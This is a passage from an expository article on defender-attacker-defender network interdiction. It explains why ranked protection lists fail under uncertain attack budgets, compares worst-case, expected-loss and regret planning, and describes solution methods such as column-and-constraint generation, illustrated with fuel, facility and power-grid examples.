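The break is also less serious than it looks. If the interdictor cut the first five links and then one more, at most 32,000 tons would get through, against 15,000 under the best six-link attack. Sticking to the list therefore lets through at most 17,000 extra tons, and only if she can cut exactly six links. It might let through no extra tons, if another six-link attack that includes the first five does equally well.

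For the railway's defender, the adversary's budget is the number of cuts the adversary can make. If the protected links are chosen optimally, making one link invulnerable raises the number of cuts needed to stop all traffic from seven to eight, and making two invulnerable raises it to ten. With three, ten cuts aren't enough. Protection adds little to the flow when there are few cuts, and most of its benefit comes in large attacks, which a planner who assumes a small budget doesn't consider.

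A change in the best attack doesn't imply a change in the best defence, or the reverse. In the example with backups, the best attack on the undefended system changes from A to the pair B1 and B2, yet a defender who can protect three sites protects the same ones in both cases. In the example with divisible protection, the best attacks are nested, since one attacker hits the larger site and two hit both, yet the best defence changes. A defender therefore has to solve her own problem for each budget and can't infer the answer from a list of likely attacks.

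### Why ranked lists fail

Planners have good reason to like ranked lists. Brown and colleagues explain that the US military typically ranks the assets it wants to defend before the budget is settled, so policymakers can then set the budget and protect as many assets from the top of the list as it allows. A ranked list is therefore a kind of hedge against uncertainty about the planner's own budget, Q, but not about the adversary's budget, r.

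A ranked list works only if the best solutions are nested, meaning that the best plan for a larger budget includes everything in the best plan for a smaller one. Brown et al. (2005) call this a "fundamental flaw" that anyone who has taken a course in discrete optimisation will recognise. Their later article gives the example of a town that can afford one bomb-disposal truck and puts it in the most central place. If the town could afford two, it would put them in two other places, from which they could reach people faster. No ranked list is right for both budgets, because the central site must come first when there is one truck but is not used when there are two.

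An artificial network takes this to the extreme. Six junctions stand in a row, and six parallel links join each junction to the next. The links in each stage have a total capacity of 36, but the stages divide it differently:

- Stage 1 has five links of capacity 7 and one of capacity 1.
- Stage 2 has four links of capacity 8 and two of capacity 2.
- Stage 3 has three links of capacity 9 and three of capacity 3.
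- Stage 4 has two links of capacity 10 and four of capacity 4.
- Stage 5 has one link of capacity 11 and five of capacity 5.

All traffic has to pass through every stage, so the narrowest stage limits the total flow, and an interdictor gains nothing by spreading her cuts over several stages. With one cut she should remove the link of capacity 11, which leaves a flow of 25. With two cuts she should instead remove both links of capacity 10, which leaves 16. With three she should remove the three links of capacity 9, and so on. No link appears in more than one of the best attacks with one to five cuts.

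| Links cut | Flow left by the best attack | Flow left by a list that starts with the 11 | Flow left by a list that starts with the three 9s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The list that starts with the most vital link is worse than the other list for every number of cuts from two to five. A planner who needs a list may therefore do better to start it with a different link.

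In *Tri-Level Optimization Algorithms for Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Network Models*, Lazzaro (2016) added a defender to the same network, against an attacker who makes five cuts. The defender's best plans are nested. With one link to protect, the defender chooses a link of capacity 7 in stage 1. With two, the defender adds a link of capacity 8 in stage 2, and so on until there is a protected route through the whole network. The surviving flow rises from 1 with no protection to 7 with five protected links.

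So a perfect list can exist for the defender on a network where none exists for the interdictor. But this list assumes that the adversary makes five cuts. If the defender can protect only one link, protecting a 7 against five cuts leaves a flow of 2, while protecting the 11 in stage 5 leaves 1. Against a single cut, the defender should protect the 11, which leaves a flow of 26 instead of 25. Solutions that are nested for an uncertain Q may therefore not be optimal when r is uncertain.

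The example with backups shows the same thing. The defender's best list is A, C, B1 against one attack and B1, A, C against two. Each list is right for every Q from one to three, as long as she knows r.

Lazzaro also cites Nehme and Morton's condition for nesting, which depends mainly on supermodularity. For an attacker, supermodularity means that each target adds at least as much damage when he is already hitting more of the others. The damage in the example with backups is supermodular, since B2 adds nothing by itself but 30 once B1 is gone. Yet the best attacks on the undefended system are not nested, because the best single target is A and the best pair is B1 and B2.

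The puzzle disappears if the attacker pays for each strike instead of having a fixed number. He does nothing if the price of a strike is above 20. Below 20 he attacks A, below 15 he adds both B1 and B2, and below 5 he adds C. Those sets are nested, as the condition implies, but he doesn't choose exactly two strikes at any price. Supermodularity ensures nesting only for the budgets that some price would lead him to choose, so it doesn't cover a budget of two. Lazzaro adds that many real problems don't meet the condition.

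Random testing does not reliably find the critical sets. On the Soviet network, the most damaging of 10,000 random attacks of each size matched or came close to the worst case for small attacks, but fell far short of it for large ones. There are more than ten billion ways to choose seven links, and very few of them do nearly as much damage as the worst-case attack.

Instead of ranking, the planner can calculate the best set separately for each budget, then look up the right one once she knows her own budget. *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem* (Royset and Wood, 2007) gives an algorithm that does this for interdictors by finding the attacks for which no other attack is both cheaper and more damaging. This approach doesn't help with r, which she may not know until after she has committed herself.

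### Defence plans for a fuel network

Alderson and colleagues list a defender's best protection of a fuel network for each number of attacks. Two depots supply one barrel of fuel to each of fourteen locations. Sending a barrel along one link costs $1, and each barrel that doesn't arrive costs $10. With no attack, the total cost is $25. Losing any one link doesn't cut off any location.

Suppose the defender can make one link invulnerable. Together with Lazzaro's results for the same network, the figures are:

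| Attacks | Cost with no protection ($) | Best link to protect | Cost with that link protected ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 10–13 | 32 |
| 2 | 62 | 2–7 | 50 |
| 3 | 87 | 10–13 or 2–7 | 80 |
| 4 | 113 | 10–13 | 82 |
| 5 | 131 | 10–13 | 104 |

A single attack can only force detours, and cutting 10–13 forces the most expensive ones. Two attacks, on 2–7 and 9–13, cut off five locations. Protecting 10–13 does not prevent this, so the cost stays at $62, while protecting 2–7 reduces it to $50. Protecting 2–7 instead of 10–13 therefore saves $12 if there are two attacks, but costs $1 more if there is only one, because the attacker can still cut 10–13. This trade-off is much better than the one in the example with A, B and C, although the cause is the same.

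With four or five attacks, the defender should again protect 10–13, as she would against one. Suppose she expects one attack but wants to plan for the worst. If she thinks at most two are possible, she changes her target. But she stays with 10–13 if she thinks up to five are possible, and two attacks would then cost her $12 more than necessary. Planning for a much larger budget can therefore leave her with the nominal plan, which isn't the best one against a slightly larger budget.

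She has more options if she can also build new links. Alderson and colleagues assume that a new link is invulnerable and costs two units, while protecting an existing link costs one. With four units to spend, the best plan against two attacks is to build 3–8 and 5–10. Against three, it is to build 3–8 and protect 10–11 and 10–13. Against four, it is to build 5–10 and protect 1–5 and 10–11. Against five, it is to build nothing and protect 2–7, 7–8, 10–11 and 10–13.

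Lazzaro tested three of these plans against other numbers of attacks. The costs in dollars were:

| Attacks | Best plan for that number | Two new links | One new link, two protected | Four protected links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 37 | 45 | 47 |
| 3 | 47 | 62 | 47 | 49 |
| 4 | 58 | 79 | 62 | 64 |
| 5 | 65 | 80 | 71 | 65 |

Building the two new links is also the best plan against one attack or none, so a planner who expects at most two attacks has no reason to choose another. Against three attacks, it costs $15 more than the best plan, which is to build one link and protect two. That plan costs $8 more than the two new links against two attacks, but saves $17 against four and $9 against five.

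The best hedge may not be the nominal plan for any budget, as with the reserve site M in the cyber and physical example. With five units to spend, Lazzaro found by trial and error a plan that builds two links and protects one. It isn't the best plan for any number of attacks from zero to five, but it is never more than $5 worse than the best. The plans that are best for zero, three and five attacks can be up to $21, $8 and $10 worse, respectively.

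Even when the best targets change with the attacker's budget, a single plan can be best or close to best across the whole range. With two units to spend, Alderson and colleagues compare building 3–8, building 5–10, and protecting both 2–7 and 10–13. Building 5–10 gives the lowest cost of the three for every number of attacks except two, where it is a close second. They recommend it for this reason, without having to say how many attacks are likely.

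### Ties

Sometimes the list of targets changes only because two plans are equally good. For three attacks on the fuel network, Alderson and colleagues protect link 10–13, while Lazzaro's table of best plans has 2–7. Both choices are correct because each leads to a cost of $80. Someone who compared only the lists might conclude that the researchers disagreed or that the problem was very sensitive to details of the method.

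Such ties are fairly common. Lazzaro solved 30 versions of the fuel problem, with zero to five units of defence and one to five attacks. Five versions had no defence to allocate, and 9 of the other 25 had more than one best plan. Ties can also involve plans that use less than the full budget. With three units against two attacks, building link 3–8 takes two units and lowers the cost to $45, and the third unit can't lower it further. That unit might as well protect 10–13, in case the number of attacks is different.

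Most standard methods return a single best plan and don't report whether others tie with it. Lazzaro's enumeration method also finds the tied plans, but it took 2,870 seconds to solve all 30 versions, compared with 430 for the faster of two standard methods.

To find out whether two budgets conflict, a planner has to compare losses as well as targets. If z₁ is her best plan against one attack, she can calculate W₂(z₁), the loss it allows from two attacks, and compare it with the smallest two-attack loss under any plan. If the two losses are equal, z₁ is best for both budgets, even if her software returned different targets for the second. In the example with A, B and C, the losses are 30 and 25, so z₁ isn't best against two attacks.

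A difference still doesn't prove a conflict if several plans tie for one attack, because she may have picked one that does worse against two. Suppose site C in that example were worth nothing and she could protect two sites. Against one attack, protecting A and any other site would reduce her loss to zero. If she chose A and C, a second attack would raise her loss to 30, but it would stay at zero if she chose A and B1.

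## What changes if the planner uses probabilities or regret?

When the best targets depend on the adversary's budget, a worst-case planner considers only the largest budget she thinks possible. She could instead assign each budget a probability, or compare each plan's result with the best result she could have achieved had she known the budget. Under either approach, smaller budgets also affect her decision, so she may choose different targets.

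### Expected loss and regret

Suppose the planner gives each budget r a probability p_r. She can then choose the plan z with the smallest expected loss,

Σ_r p_r · W_r(z).

Liberatore, Scaparra and Daskin used this rule in their facility model. The rule assumes that the planner can say how likely each budget is and that her plan doesn't affect the budget. It also treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 10.

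Regret is the loss under the chosen plan minus the loss under the plan that would have been best for the budget that occurred. If W*_r is the smallest loss that any plan allows against budget r, the regret is W_r(z) − W*_r. Relative regret divides this difference by W*_r. Liberatore and Scaparra (2009), in *Optimization and Analysis of Protection Strategies for Supply Chains*, proposed minimising the expected relative regret,

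Σ_r p_r · (W_r(z) − W*_r) / W*_r.

This rule needs the same probabilities, and it works only if W*_r is above zero for every budget.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. The planner finds each plan's largest regret over all the budgets she considers possible, then picks the plan for which that figure is smallest:

min over z of max over r of [ W_r(z) − W*_r ].

The planner can use relative regret in the same formula, as Liberatore and Scaparra do. The rule assumes that she can list the possible budgets and that she cares about how far her plan falls short of the best plan for whichever budget occurs.

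In the example with sites A, B1, B2 and C, protecting A leaves a loss of 5 from one attack and 30 from two, while protecting B1 leaves 20 and 25. A worst-case planner protects B1, because 25 is less than 30. A minimax-regret planner protects A, because her largest regret is then 5 (if two attacks come), compared with 15 for protecting B1 (if one comes).

A planner who minimises expected loss also chooses A unless the probability of two attacks is above 0.75. If the planner minimises expected relative regret instead, the threshold rises to about 0.94, because a regret of 15 is 300 per cent of the best one-attack loss, while a regret of 5 is only 20 per cent of the best two-attack loss.

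Liberatore and Scaparra show where this difference comes from. Apart from a constant, expected relative regret is

Σ_r (p_r / W*_r) · W_r(z),

which is an expected loss with each probability divided by the best loss for that budget. Large attacks have large best losses, so they get less weight. In the example, the planner in effect treats one attack as five times likelier, relative to two, than she believes it is.

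Larger attacks never do less damage, so expected loss tends to favour plans that are good against large attacks. Dividing by W*_r is meant to correct this, but the tendency isn't obviously a fault. Expected loss compares two plans by the difference in their losses at each budget, so a large attack affects the choice only if the plans' losses differ at that budget. Using regret without the division doesn't change the choice. As the economist Charles Manski points out in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, minimising expected absolute regret always gives the same choice as maximising expected welfare, because the best achievable result in each case doesn't depend on what the planner picks.

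A drawback of that division is that relative regret can depend partly on costs that no plan can affect. Suppose the system in the example also costs 100 to run on an ordinary day, and the planner includes this in the loss. The attacks, the sites and her absolute regrets stay the same, but the relative regrets shrink to 4 per cent for A and about 14 per cent for B1, and the threshold drops from 0.94 to 0.78. The facility problem has the same drawback because its loss is the total weighted distance after the attack, which includes the distance people would have travelled anyway.

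### Budgets between the smallest and the largest

The fuel network from the previous section shows what the intermediate budgets can do. With four units to spend, Lazzaro compared three plans against two to five attacks. Their regrets, in dollars, are:

| Plan | Two attacks | Three | Four | Five | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two new links | 0 | 15 | 21 | 15 | 21 |
| One new link, two protected | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
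| Four protected links | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

A worst-case planner who thinks five attacks are possible protects four links. Of these three plans, the one with a single new link has the smallest maximum regret. It is the best possible plan only against three attacks, so a planner who considered only the smallest and largest budgets would not have computed it.

Minimizing expected loss can lead to the same plan. The plan with one new link costs $2 less than the plan with four protected links if there are two, three or four attacks, and $6 more if there are five. So the planner should protect four links only if she puts the chance of five attacks above 25 per cent. She should build both new links only if she thinks two attacks are more likely than not.

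### Twenty sites in Britain

Liberatore and Scaparra compared these rules on the 250 largest urban areas in England, Wales and Scotland, using the 2001 census. Each area's demand is its population in thousands, and distances are in miles along the Earth's surface. The sites are located where they would serve these areas best if nobody attacked.

In one worked case there are 20 sites, the defender can protect two, and the attacker strikes one to three. The best pair to protect against one attack is sites 1 and 2. The best pair against two is sites 1 and 8. The weighted distances after the worst strike are:

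| Sites protected | One attack | Two attacks | Three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 601,801 | 809,010 | 992,910 |
| 1 and 8 | 615,586 | 733,602 | 946,701 |

For three attacks, the solver returned sites 1 and 11 instead, but this pair gives the same losses as 1 and 8 for every number of attacks. If the defender protects 1 and 2, the worst two-site strike hits 8 and 11. Protecting either 8 or 11 prevents that strike, so the two sites seem to back each other up much as B1 and B2 do.

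A planner who expects one attack can hedge by protecting 1 and 8. If only one attack comes, hedging leaves her 2.3 per cent worse off. If she doesn't hedge, her relative regret is 10.3 per cent when two attacks come and 4.9 per cent when three come. Between these two plans, minimax regret and worst-case planning both favour protecting 1 and 8.

Expected loss also favours sites 1 and 8 under the probabilities in the example, which make smaller attacks more likely. Liberatore and Scaparra print these as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.16, which don't add up to one. Their formula gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and these fractions reproduce the expected relative regrets they report, which are 4.24 per cent for sites 1 and 2 and 1.15 per cent for sites 1 and 8. With the same fractions, the expected loss is about 736,100 for sites 1 and 2 and 710,100 for sites 1 and 8, so hedging lowers the expected loss even though a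 single attack is as likely as the two larger attacks combined.

If the adversary will make either one attack or three, the planner should protect 1 and 2 only if one attack is more than 77 per cent likely, because hedging loses 13,785 when one comes and saves 46,209 when three come. If the alternative to one attack is two, hedging saves 75,408 when two come, and the threshold rises to about 85 per cent. The possibility of two attacks is therefore the strongest reason to hedge, but it doesn't affect a worst-case calculation in which three are possible.

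A planner who uses expected relative regret needs less certainty, because this measure gives the larger attack less weight. When only one or three attacks are possible, the threshold is about 68 per cent.

### Five models on 52 instances

The full study covers 52 instances, with systems of 10, 20 and 30 sites. The defender can protect between 10 and 30 per cent of the sites, and the maximum number of attacks, R, ranges from two to five. Liberatore and Scaparra solved each instance with five models. Two minimise expected loss, one assuming that larger attacks are more likely and the other that smaller ones are. Another two minimise expected relative regret under the same two assumptions. The fifth minimises the largest relative regret. When larger attacks are more likely, the probability of r attacks is 2r / (R(R + 1)), so when R is five, five attacks are five times as likely as one. The other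 distribution reverses this order.

They then scored each model's plan by the other four models' measures. A plan scores 0 per cent if no other plan does better by that measure, and 100 per cent if it is as bad as the plan an attacker would choose if he could place the defences. The score is a share of the range between the best and worst plans, so a score of 1 per cent doesn't mean 1 per cent more loss.

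The choice of model made little difference on average. The largest average gap was 1.49 per cent, for plans that minimised expected relative regret assuming small attacks were likely, but were scored by expected loss assuming large attacks were likely. However, in five of the comparisons between models, at least one instance had a gap above 15 per cent.

The choice of probabilities affected plan quality more than the choice between expected loss and expected relative regret, which gave plans of similar quality when the probabilities were the same. Plans made for large attacks also did fairly well when small ones were likelier, but plans made for small attacks could do very badly when large ones were likelier. The most robust model minimised expected relative regret with large attacks set as likely, and its maximum gaps stayed below 9 per cent on every other measure. The same model did worst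 when small attacks were set as likely. Minimax regret ranked third by total maximum gap, and its gaps were similar on every measure. Liberatore and Scaparra recommend it for planners who lack good probability estimates.

That ranking depends partly on which measures were used. Each expected-loss model has a close counterpart among the expected-regret models, and its plans are bound to score well on that counterpart's measure, but minimax regret has no close counterpart. The study doesn't show how worst-case planning would compare, because it isn't one of the five models.

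One of the widest disagreements came in a system of ten sites, with two to protect and up to five attacks. All five models protect Greater London, but they differ on the second site:

- With small attacks likely, both models protect North Lanarkshire in Scotland.
- With large attacks likely, both protect West Yorkshire.
- Minimax regret protects Tyneside, in north-east England.

Scotland has only two of the ten sites, so two strikes can leave it without any. Small attacks do little harm in the south, because its sites are close together and have no capacity limits, so any survivor can take over its neighbours' customers. But four or five strikes could remove most of the sites in this much more populous region, so a planner who expects that many protects West Yorkshire. Tyneside lies between the two groups, and a planner using either set of probabilities wouldn't have chosen it.

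The Scottish plan had a gap of 17.5 per cent when scored by largest regret and 16.7 per cent when scored by expected loss, assuming large attacks were likely. Liberatore and Scaparra picked this instance because its gaps were so high, so it is weak evidence of how often planners face such a choice.

### Should likelihood matter?

Worst-case planning is often criticized for ignoring likelihood. In the example with A, B1, B2 and C, a worst-case planner who is 99 per cent sure of a single attack still protects B1, and her expected loss is 20.05 when it could have been 5.25. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that the same rule, which the philosopher John Rawls had used in his account of justice, would lead to absurd decisions. The rule is called maximin when the outcomes are benefits instead of losses. Harsanyi preferred expected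 utility.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that, in the medical and social treatment problems it studies, a maximin planner keeps the existing treatment regardless of the data. An interdiction planner who uses a fixed upper limit on the adversary's budget likewise ignores most intelligence reports.

The complaint is strongest when one possibility is bad whatever the planner does. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give the example of a firm for which every outcome in a recession is worse than every outcome in a boom. A firm that plans for the worst case therefore ignores the boom. An uncertain attack budget can easily have the same structure. In the attack example, the loss is 5 or 20 from one attack and 25 or 30 from two, so the ranges don't overlap.

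Such cases also weaken the formal argument for the rule. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) examines which axioms, or basic principles of choice, each criterion of this kind satisfies. If the same outcomes are possible in every state of the world, only worst-case planning satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for it. Puppe and Schlag prove that this is no longer true when the ranges don't overlap. A planner who judged plans only by the one-attack losses, and so protected A, would also satisfy those axioms. The axioms for minimax regret have the same problem, so a planner can't rely on axioms of this kind to choose between the two rules here.

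The best defence of worst-case planning is that it caps the loss. If the system collapses once the loss passes 28, a planner may well want to protect B1 and keep the loss to 25. But she can also account for a collapse by assigning it a larger loss, say 100. The largest regret is then 75 for protecting A and 15 for protecting B1, and protecting B1 has the lower expected loss if the probability of two attacks is above about 17 per cent. All three rules can therefore lead her to protect B1, and she needs the worst-case rule only if she can't say how bad a collapse would be.

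Minimax regret also doesn't take likelihood into account. A planner who is 99 per cent sure that the adversary's budget is two attacks still protects A, as long as she considers a budget of one possible. If she rules out a budget of one, she switches to B1. Her plan no longer depends only on the largest budget in the range, but it can depend on the smallest, even when that budget is unlikely.

Minimizing regret does protect against preparing too heavily. In *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who divides her use among several encryption algorithms without knowing how much effort an attacker can afford. They argue that worst-case planning may make her accept slow or costly algorithms unnecessarily. In their test, the attacker has one of five budgets, and each plan is scored by the defender's gain. If the attacker has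 the smallest budget, the best plan gains 70.2, and the plan for the largest budget gains 26.3 less. The minimax-regret plan is never more than 3.3 below the best plan, whichever budget the attacker has.

Against the largest budget, though, the minimax-regret plan gives up 3.3 of a best achievable gain of 19.1, or about 17 per cent. The plan for the smallest budget does nearly as well as the minimax-regret plan, with a largest regret of 4.2. This is the opposite of the British result, where plans made for large attacks were safer. One reason is that the plan for the strongest attacker leaves out an algorithm called AES-256-GCM, which is useless against that attacker but among the defender's best against the weakest. The numbers are rough, because Kouam and colleagues estimated many of the success rates and added up the logarithms of the computing effort that different attacks need, rather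 than the effort itself.

### Where would the probabilities come from?

The usual objection to using expected loss is that nobody knows the probabilities it requires. Liberatore and Scaparra accept this objection for rare events such as terrorism, where a coordinated attack on several sites may be as likely as an attack on one.

But a planner doesn't always need an exact probability. To choose between A and B1, she only has to decide whether two attacks are more than 75 per cent likely, and many planners could do that even if they couldn't defend an estimate of, say, 40 per cent. The objection is more serious when the range she finds plausible includes 75 per cent, or when there are several possible budgets and she has to give each a probability.

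*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) criticises treating all the possibilities as equally likely, because the answer then depends on how the planner describes them. Suppose up to three attacks are possible in the example. Protecting A instead of B1 is better by 15 if one attack comes, but worse by 5 if two come and by 10 if three come. If the planner gives one, two and three attacks a probability of a third each, the plans tie. If she instead gives "one" and "more than one" a half each, two and three attacks get a quarter each, and protecting A is clearly better, even though she knows no more about the attacker than before.

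Some theorists reply that the planner can't avoid using probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if she had probabilities and maximised expected utility. Manski isn't convinced that this helps a planner, because the theorem doesn't require the implied probabilities to be realistic. She could be consistent and still protect the wrong sites. He also cites Daniel Ellsberg, who observed in 1961 that thoughtful people sometimes deliberately break Savage's axioms when they don't know the odds, and stand by their choices on reflection.

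Manski describes an intermediate approach in which the planner gives a range for each probability and then considers the worst case within it. Suppose she puts the chance of two attacks between 50 and 90 per cent. Protecting B1 gives the lower maximum expected loss (24.5, against 27.5 for A), but protecting A gives the lower maximum expected regret (4.5, against 7.5 for B1). The range lets her use what she does know, but she still has to decide whether to judge plans by loss or by regret.

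### Regret and the list of alternatives

Regret compares a plan with the best alternative, so changing the alternatives can change the choice. Suppose the planner can choose only from the three plans in the fuel-network table. The plan with one new link has a largest regret of $8, and the plan with four protected links has a largest regret of $10, so she chooses the new link. Then she learns that she can't build both new links, which rules out the third plan. Of the two remaining plans, the new link costs at most $6 more than protecting four links, when five attacks come, while protecting four links never costs over $2 more than the new link. She therefore switches to protecting four links, although neither plan's costs have changed.

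Decision theorists call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and many consider it a mark of irrational choice. Worst-case planning and expected loss don't have this problem, because each plan's score depends only on its own losses. Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition that Puppe and Schlag describe, under which adding a plan can change the order of the others only if the new plan beats all of them in at least one state (here, a budget). Building both new links beats all the other plans when the budget is two attacks.

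Two replies defend the switch. Manski argues that a planner wants a good result from the options she actually has, so she has no reason to worry about what she would have chosen from a different set. Nehring goes further and says that a robust choice ought to depend on the options. On this view, robustness is a property of choosing a plan from a particular set, not of the plan itself. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses such switches to identify when a chooser sees her situation as ambiguous.

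Manski's reply works better for some planners than for others. In the basic facility problem, any Q sites make a plan, so the list of plans is already fixed. In practice, an owner may refuse protection or a ministry may rule out a site, and the planner then has to decide whether a plan she can't carry out should still count as the best she could have done. If different agencies submit the plans, an agency could change which of its rivals' plans wins by submitting one that it knows will lose. A planner who uses regret can guard against this by fixing the list of feasible plans before anyone calculates the regrets.

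## How is a hedged plan computed, and how is the trade-off with nominal performance traced?

A planner can compare three or four plans by hand once she has their losses, but real systems have far too many plans for that. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to protect 12 of 60 sites, and she would need to find the attacker's best strike against each of them for every possible budget. Practical methods therefore search the plans indirectly, by working with the attacker's options.

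### Listing the strikes

Liberatore and colleagues turn the facility game into a single optimisation problem. For each budget r, they list every set of r sites that the attacker could destroy. They find the cost c_h of each strike h by assigning every customer to the nearest surviving site. This cost doesn't depend on the defender's plan, so they compute it only once.

A strike is covered if the plan protects at least one of its sites. The attacker can't carry out a covered strike, and he never gains by attacking a protected site. So W_r is the cost of the most damaging uncovered strike on r sites, and the defender must cover the most damaging strikes by protecting only Q sites.

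Let z_j be 1 if the plan protects site j, let y_h be 1 if strike h counts as covered, and let I_h be the set of sites that strike h destroys. The problem is then to minimise the expected loss,

Σ_r p_r · W_r

subject to

- Σ_j z_j ≤ Q,
- y_h ≤ Σ_{j in I_h} z_j for every strike h,
- W_r ≥ c_h · (1 − y_h) for every strike h on r sites,

where each z_j is 0 or 1 and each y_h lies between 0 and 1. The second constraint stops a strike from counting as covered unless the plan protects one of its sites. The third makes W_r at least as large as the cost of every uncovered strike. Because the solver is minimising, it pushes each W_r down until it equals the largest of these costs.

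The same constraints work for other decision rules. A worst-case planner minimises W_R alone. For minimax regret, she minimises a new variable t that must be at least W_r − W*_r for every budget r, where W*_r is the smallest loss any plan allows against that budget.

The weakness of this model is its size. With 60 sites and up to five attacks, it must list 5,985,197 strikes, with two constraints for each.

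### Discarding most of the list

Most strikes can't affect the answer, and Liberatore and colleagues identify many of them by first solving the problem separately for each budget r. This gives W*_r, the smallest worst-case loss W_r that any plan can achieve. A strike on r sites that causes a loss smaller than W*_r is never the worst case, so they delete it.

The separate solutions also supply R candidate plans. Liberatore and colleagues work out the expected loss of each one over all the budgets and call the lowest of these figures Z̃. The best hedged plan has an expected loss of at most Z̃. Even if it did as well as possible against every other budget, its loss against budget r could be no more than

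U_r = (Z̃ − Σ_{m≠r} p_m · W*_m) / p_r.

The plan must therefore cover any strike on r sites that costs more than U_r. The solver only has to determine which of the strikes costing between W*_r and U_r to cover.

In the example with sites A, B1, B2 and C, suppose one and two attacks are equally likely. The smallest possible losses are 5 and 25 respectively, and the two nominal plans have expected losses of 17.5 (protecting A) and 22.5 (protecting B1). So Z̃ is 17.5, U_1 is 10 and U_2 is 30. Six of the ten possible strikes cause too little loss to matter. Destroying A alone causes a loss of 20, which is above U_1, so the plan must protect A. Since the defender can protect only one site, this is the solution.

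On the data for London, Ontario, with 50 sites, ten to protect and up to three attacks, the full model took 3,333 seconds to solve. With the bounds it took 0.17 seconds, although the paper doesn't make clear whether this includes solving the separate problems. About 36 per cent of the strikes were still undecided, so a shorter list can't fully explain the speedup. The bounds also force the solver to cover the worst strikes and give it a good plan to start from, and these two effects probably matter more.

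The bounds delay the growth in computing time but don't prevent it. With up to five attacks instead of three, the same system took 718 seconds. With 60 sites, 12 to protect and up to five attacks, the program ran out of memory on two of the three data sets. Liberatore and colleagues estimate that computing time rises with roughly the seventh to ninth power of the number of sites, so doubling the sites would multiply the time by more than a hundred.

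A shortcut is to protect every site that appears in all the nominal plans and choose the rest only from sites that appear in at least one. This reduced the computing time from 718 seconds to 167. It missed the best plan in only three of the test instances, by at most 0.14 per cent, but that accuracy is not guaranteed. In one instance that Liberatore and colleagues generated to test such rules, the best hedged plan protected a site that was in none of the nominal plans or the worst strikes against them. That site was valuable only as a compromise, like the reserve site M in the cyber and physical example.

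### Adding attacks one at a time

The planner can also start with an empty list and add strikes only as she needs them. Zeng and Zhao set out the most widely used version of this idea, column-and-constraint generation, in *Solving Two-stage Robust Optimization Problems by A Constraint-and-Column Generation Method* (2011). It alternates between two problems:

1. The master problem finds the best plan against the attacks on the list so far. The real attacker has more options than this, so the result is a lower bound on the loss.
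2. The subproblem finds the worst attack on that plan. The planner could adopt the plan and lose exactly this much, so the result is an upper bound.

If the bounds differ, she adds the new attack to the list and repeats both steps. When they meet, the plan is optimal.

Suppose the attacker in the A, B1, B2 and C example has exactly two attacks, and the defender starts by protecting C. The worst strike hits B1 and B2 for a loss of 30, so it goes on the list. The best plan against this strike is to protect B1, which prevents all loss, so the lower bound is 0. The attacker then destroys A and C for a loss of 25. With both strikes on the list, protecting B1 is still best, and the lower bound rises to 25. The bounds now meet, with two of the six possible strikes on the list.

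The method suits power grids, where calculating the damage from even one attack means solving an optimisation problem. *Reliability Evaluation and Defense Strategy Development for Cyber-physical Power Systems* (Xiang, 2017) applies it to a grid whose defender doesn't know how many lines the attacker can cut. The defender protects some lines, the attacker cuts others, and the grid's operator then adjusts the generators to minimise the loss of supply. Each attack on the list adds its own copy of the operator's decisions (the new columns) and of the physical limits on them (the new constraints).

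In the subproblem, the attacker maximises the loss while the operator minimises it. The operator's part is a linear programme, so it has a matching maximisation, called its dual, with the same best value. Xiang substitutes the dual to combine both players' decisions into one maximisation that standard software can solve.

Xiang handles several budgets by solving the subproblem once for each budget in every round and adding the resulting attacks to the master problem as a bundle. The master problem then minimises the largest expected loss over the bundles. It could instead use the worst attack found so far for each budget. The lower bound would never be weaker, and it could be stronger if, for example, the worst three-line attack and the worst five-line attack were found in different rounds.

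On a standard test grid with 38 lines, two possible budgets and two lines to protect, Xiang's program took 380 seconds on an ordinary laptop. With four possible budgets and three lines to protect, it took 1,097 seconds. A larger grid with 80 branches took 1,354 seconds with only two budgets.

*A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that the method always finishes, within a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of basic options the attacker has. This guarantee is weak because that number can be enormous, so the method is fast only if a few attacks settle the plan. In Zeng and Zhao's own test on a problem of locating facilities and shipping goods, it was about ten times as fast as older methods.

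The method has more trouble when the last player also makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a depot. Lefebvre, Schmidt and Thürauf (2023), in *Column Generation in Column-and-Constraint Generation for Adjustable Robust Optimization*, report that such decisions quickly make the problems too large to solve to optimality in reasonable time. The dual of a linear programme also no longer gives an exact replacement for the last player's problem.

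The facility problem avoids this difficulty because its customers go to the nearest site. *Efficient Solution Methods for a General r-Interdiction Median Problem with Fortification* solves a version that also includes random failures, again by adding constraints as they become necessary. Its plans cost up to 13.2 per cent less than those of an earlier greedy method, which picks one site at a time.

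### Tracing the trade-off

All these methods return one plan for one set of probabilities. A planner who has an assumed budget r₀, but worries about a larger budget R, may prefer to see what each degree of hedging would cost. She can minimise the loss at the larger budget while capping the loss at the assumed one:

minimise W_R(z) subject to W_{r₀}(z) ≤ C.

If the planner sets the cap C to W*_{r₀}, the price of hedging is zero and she gets a nominal plan. If several nominal plans tie, she gets the one with the smallest loss at R. As she raises C, the plan can give up more at r₀ to reduce the loss at R. Once C is high enough, it no longer constrains the plan, and she gets the worst-case plan.

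The cap is easy to add to the covering model. The plan must cover every strike on r₀ sites that costs more than C, which adds simple constraints of the same kind that the bound U_r already produces.

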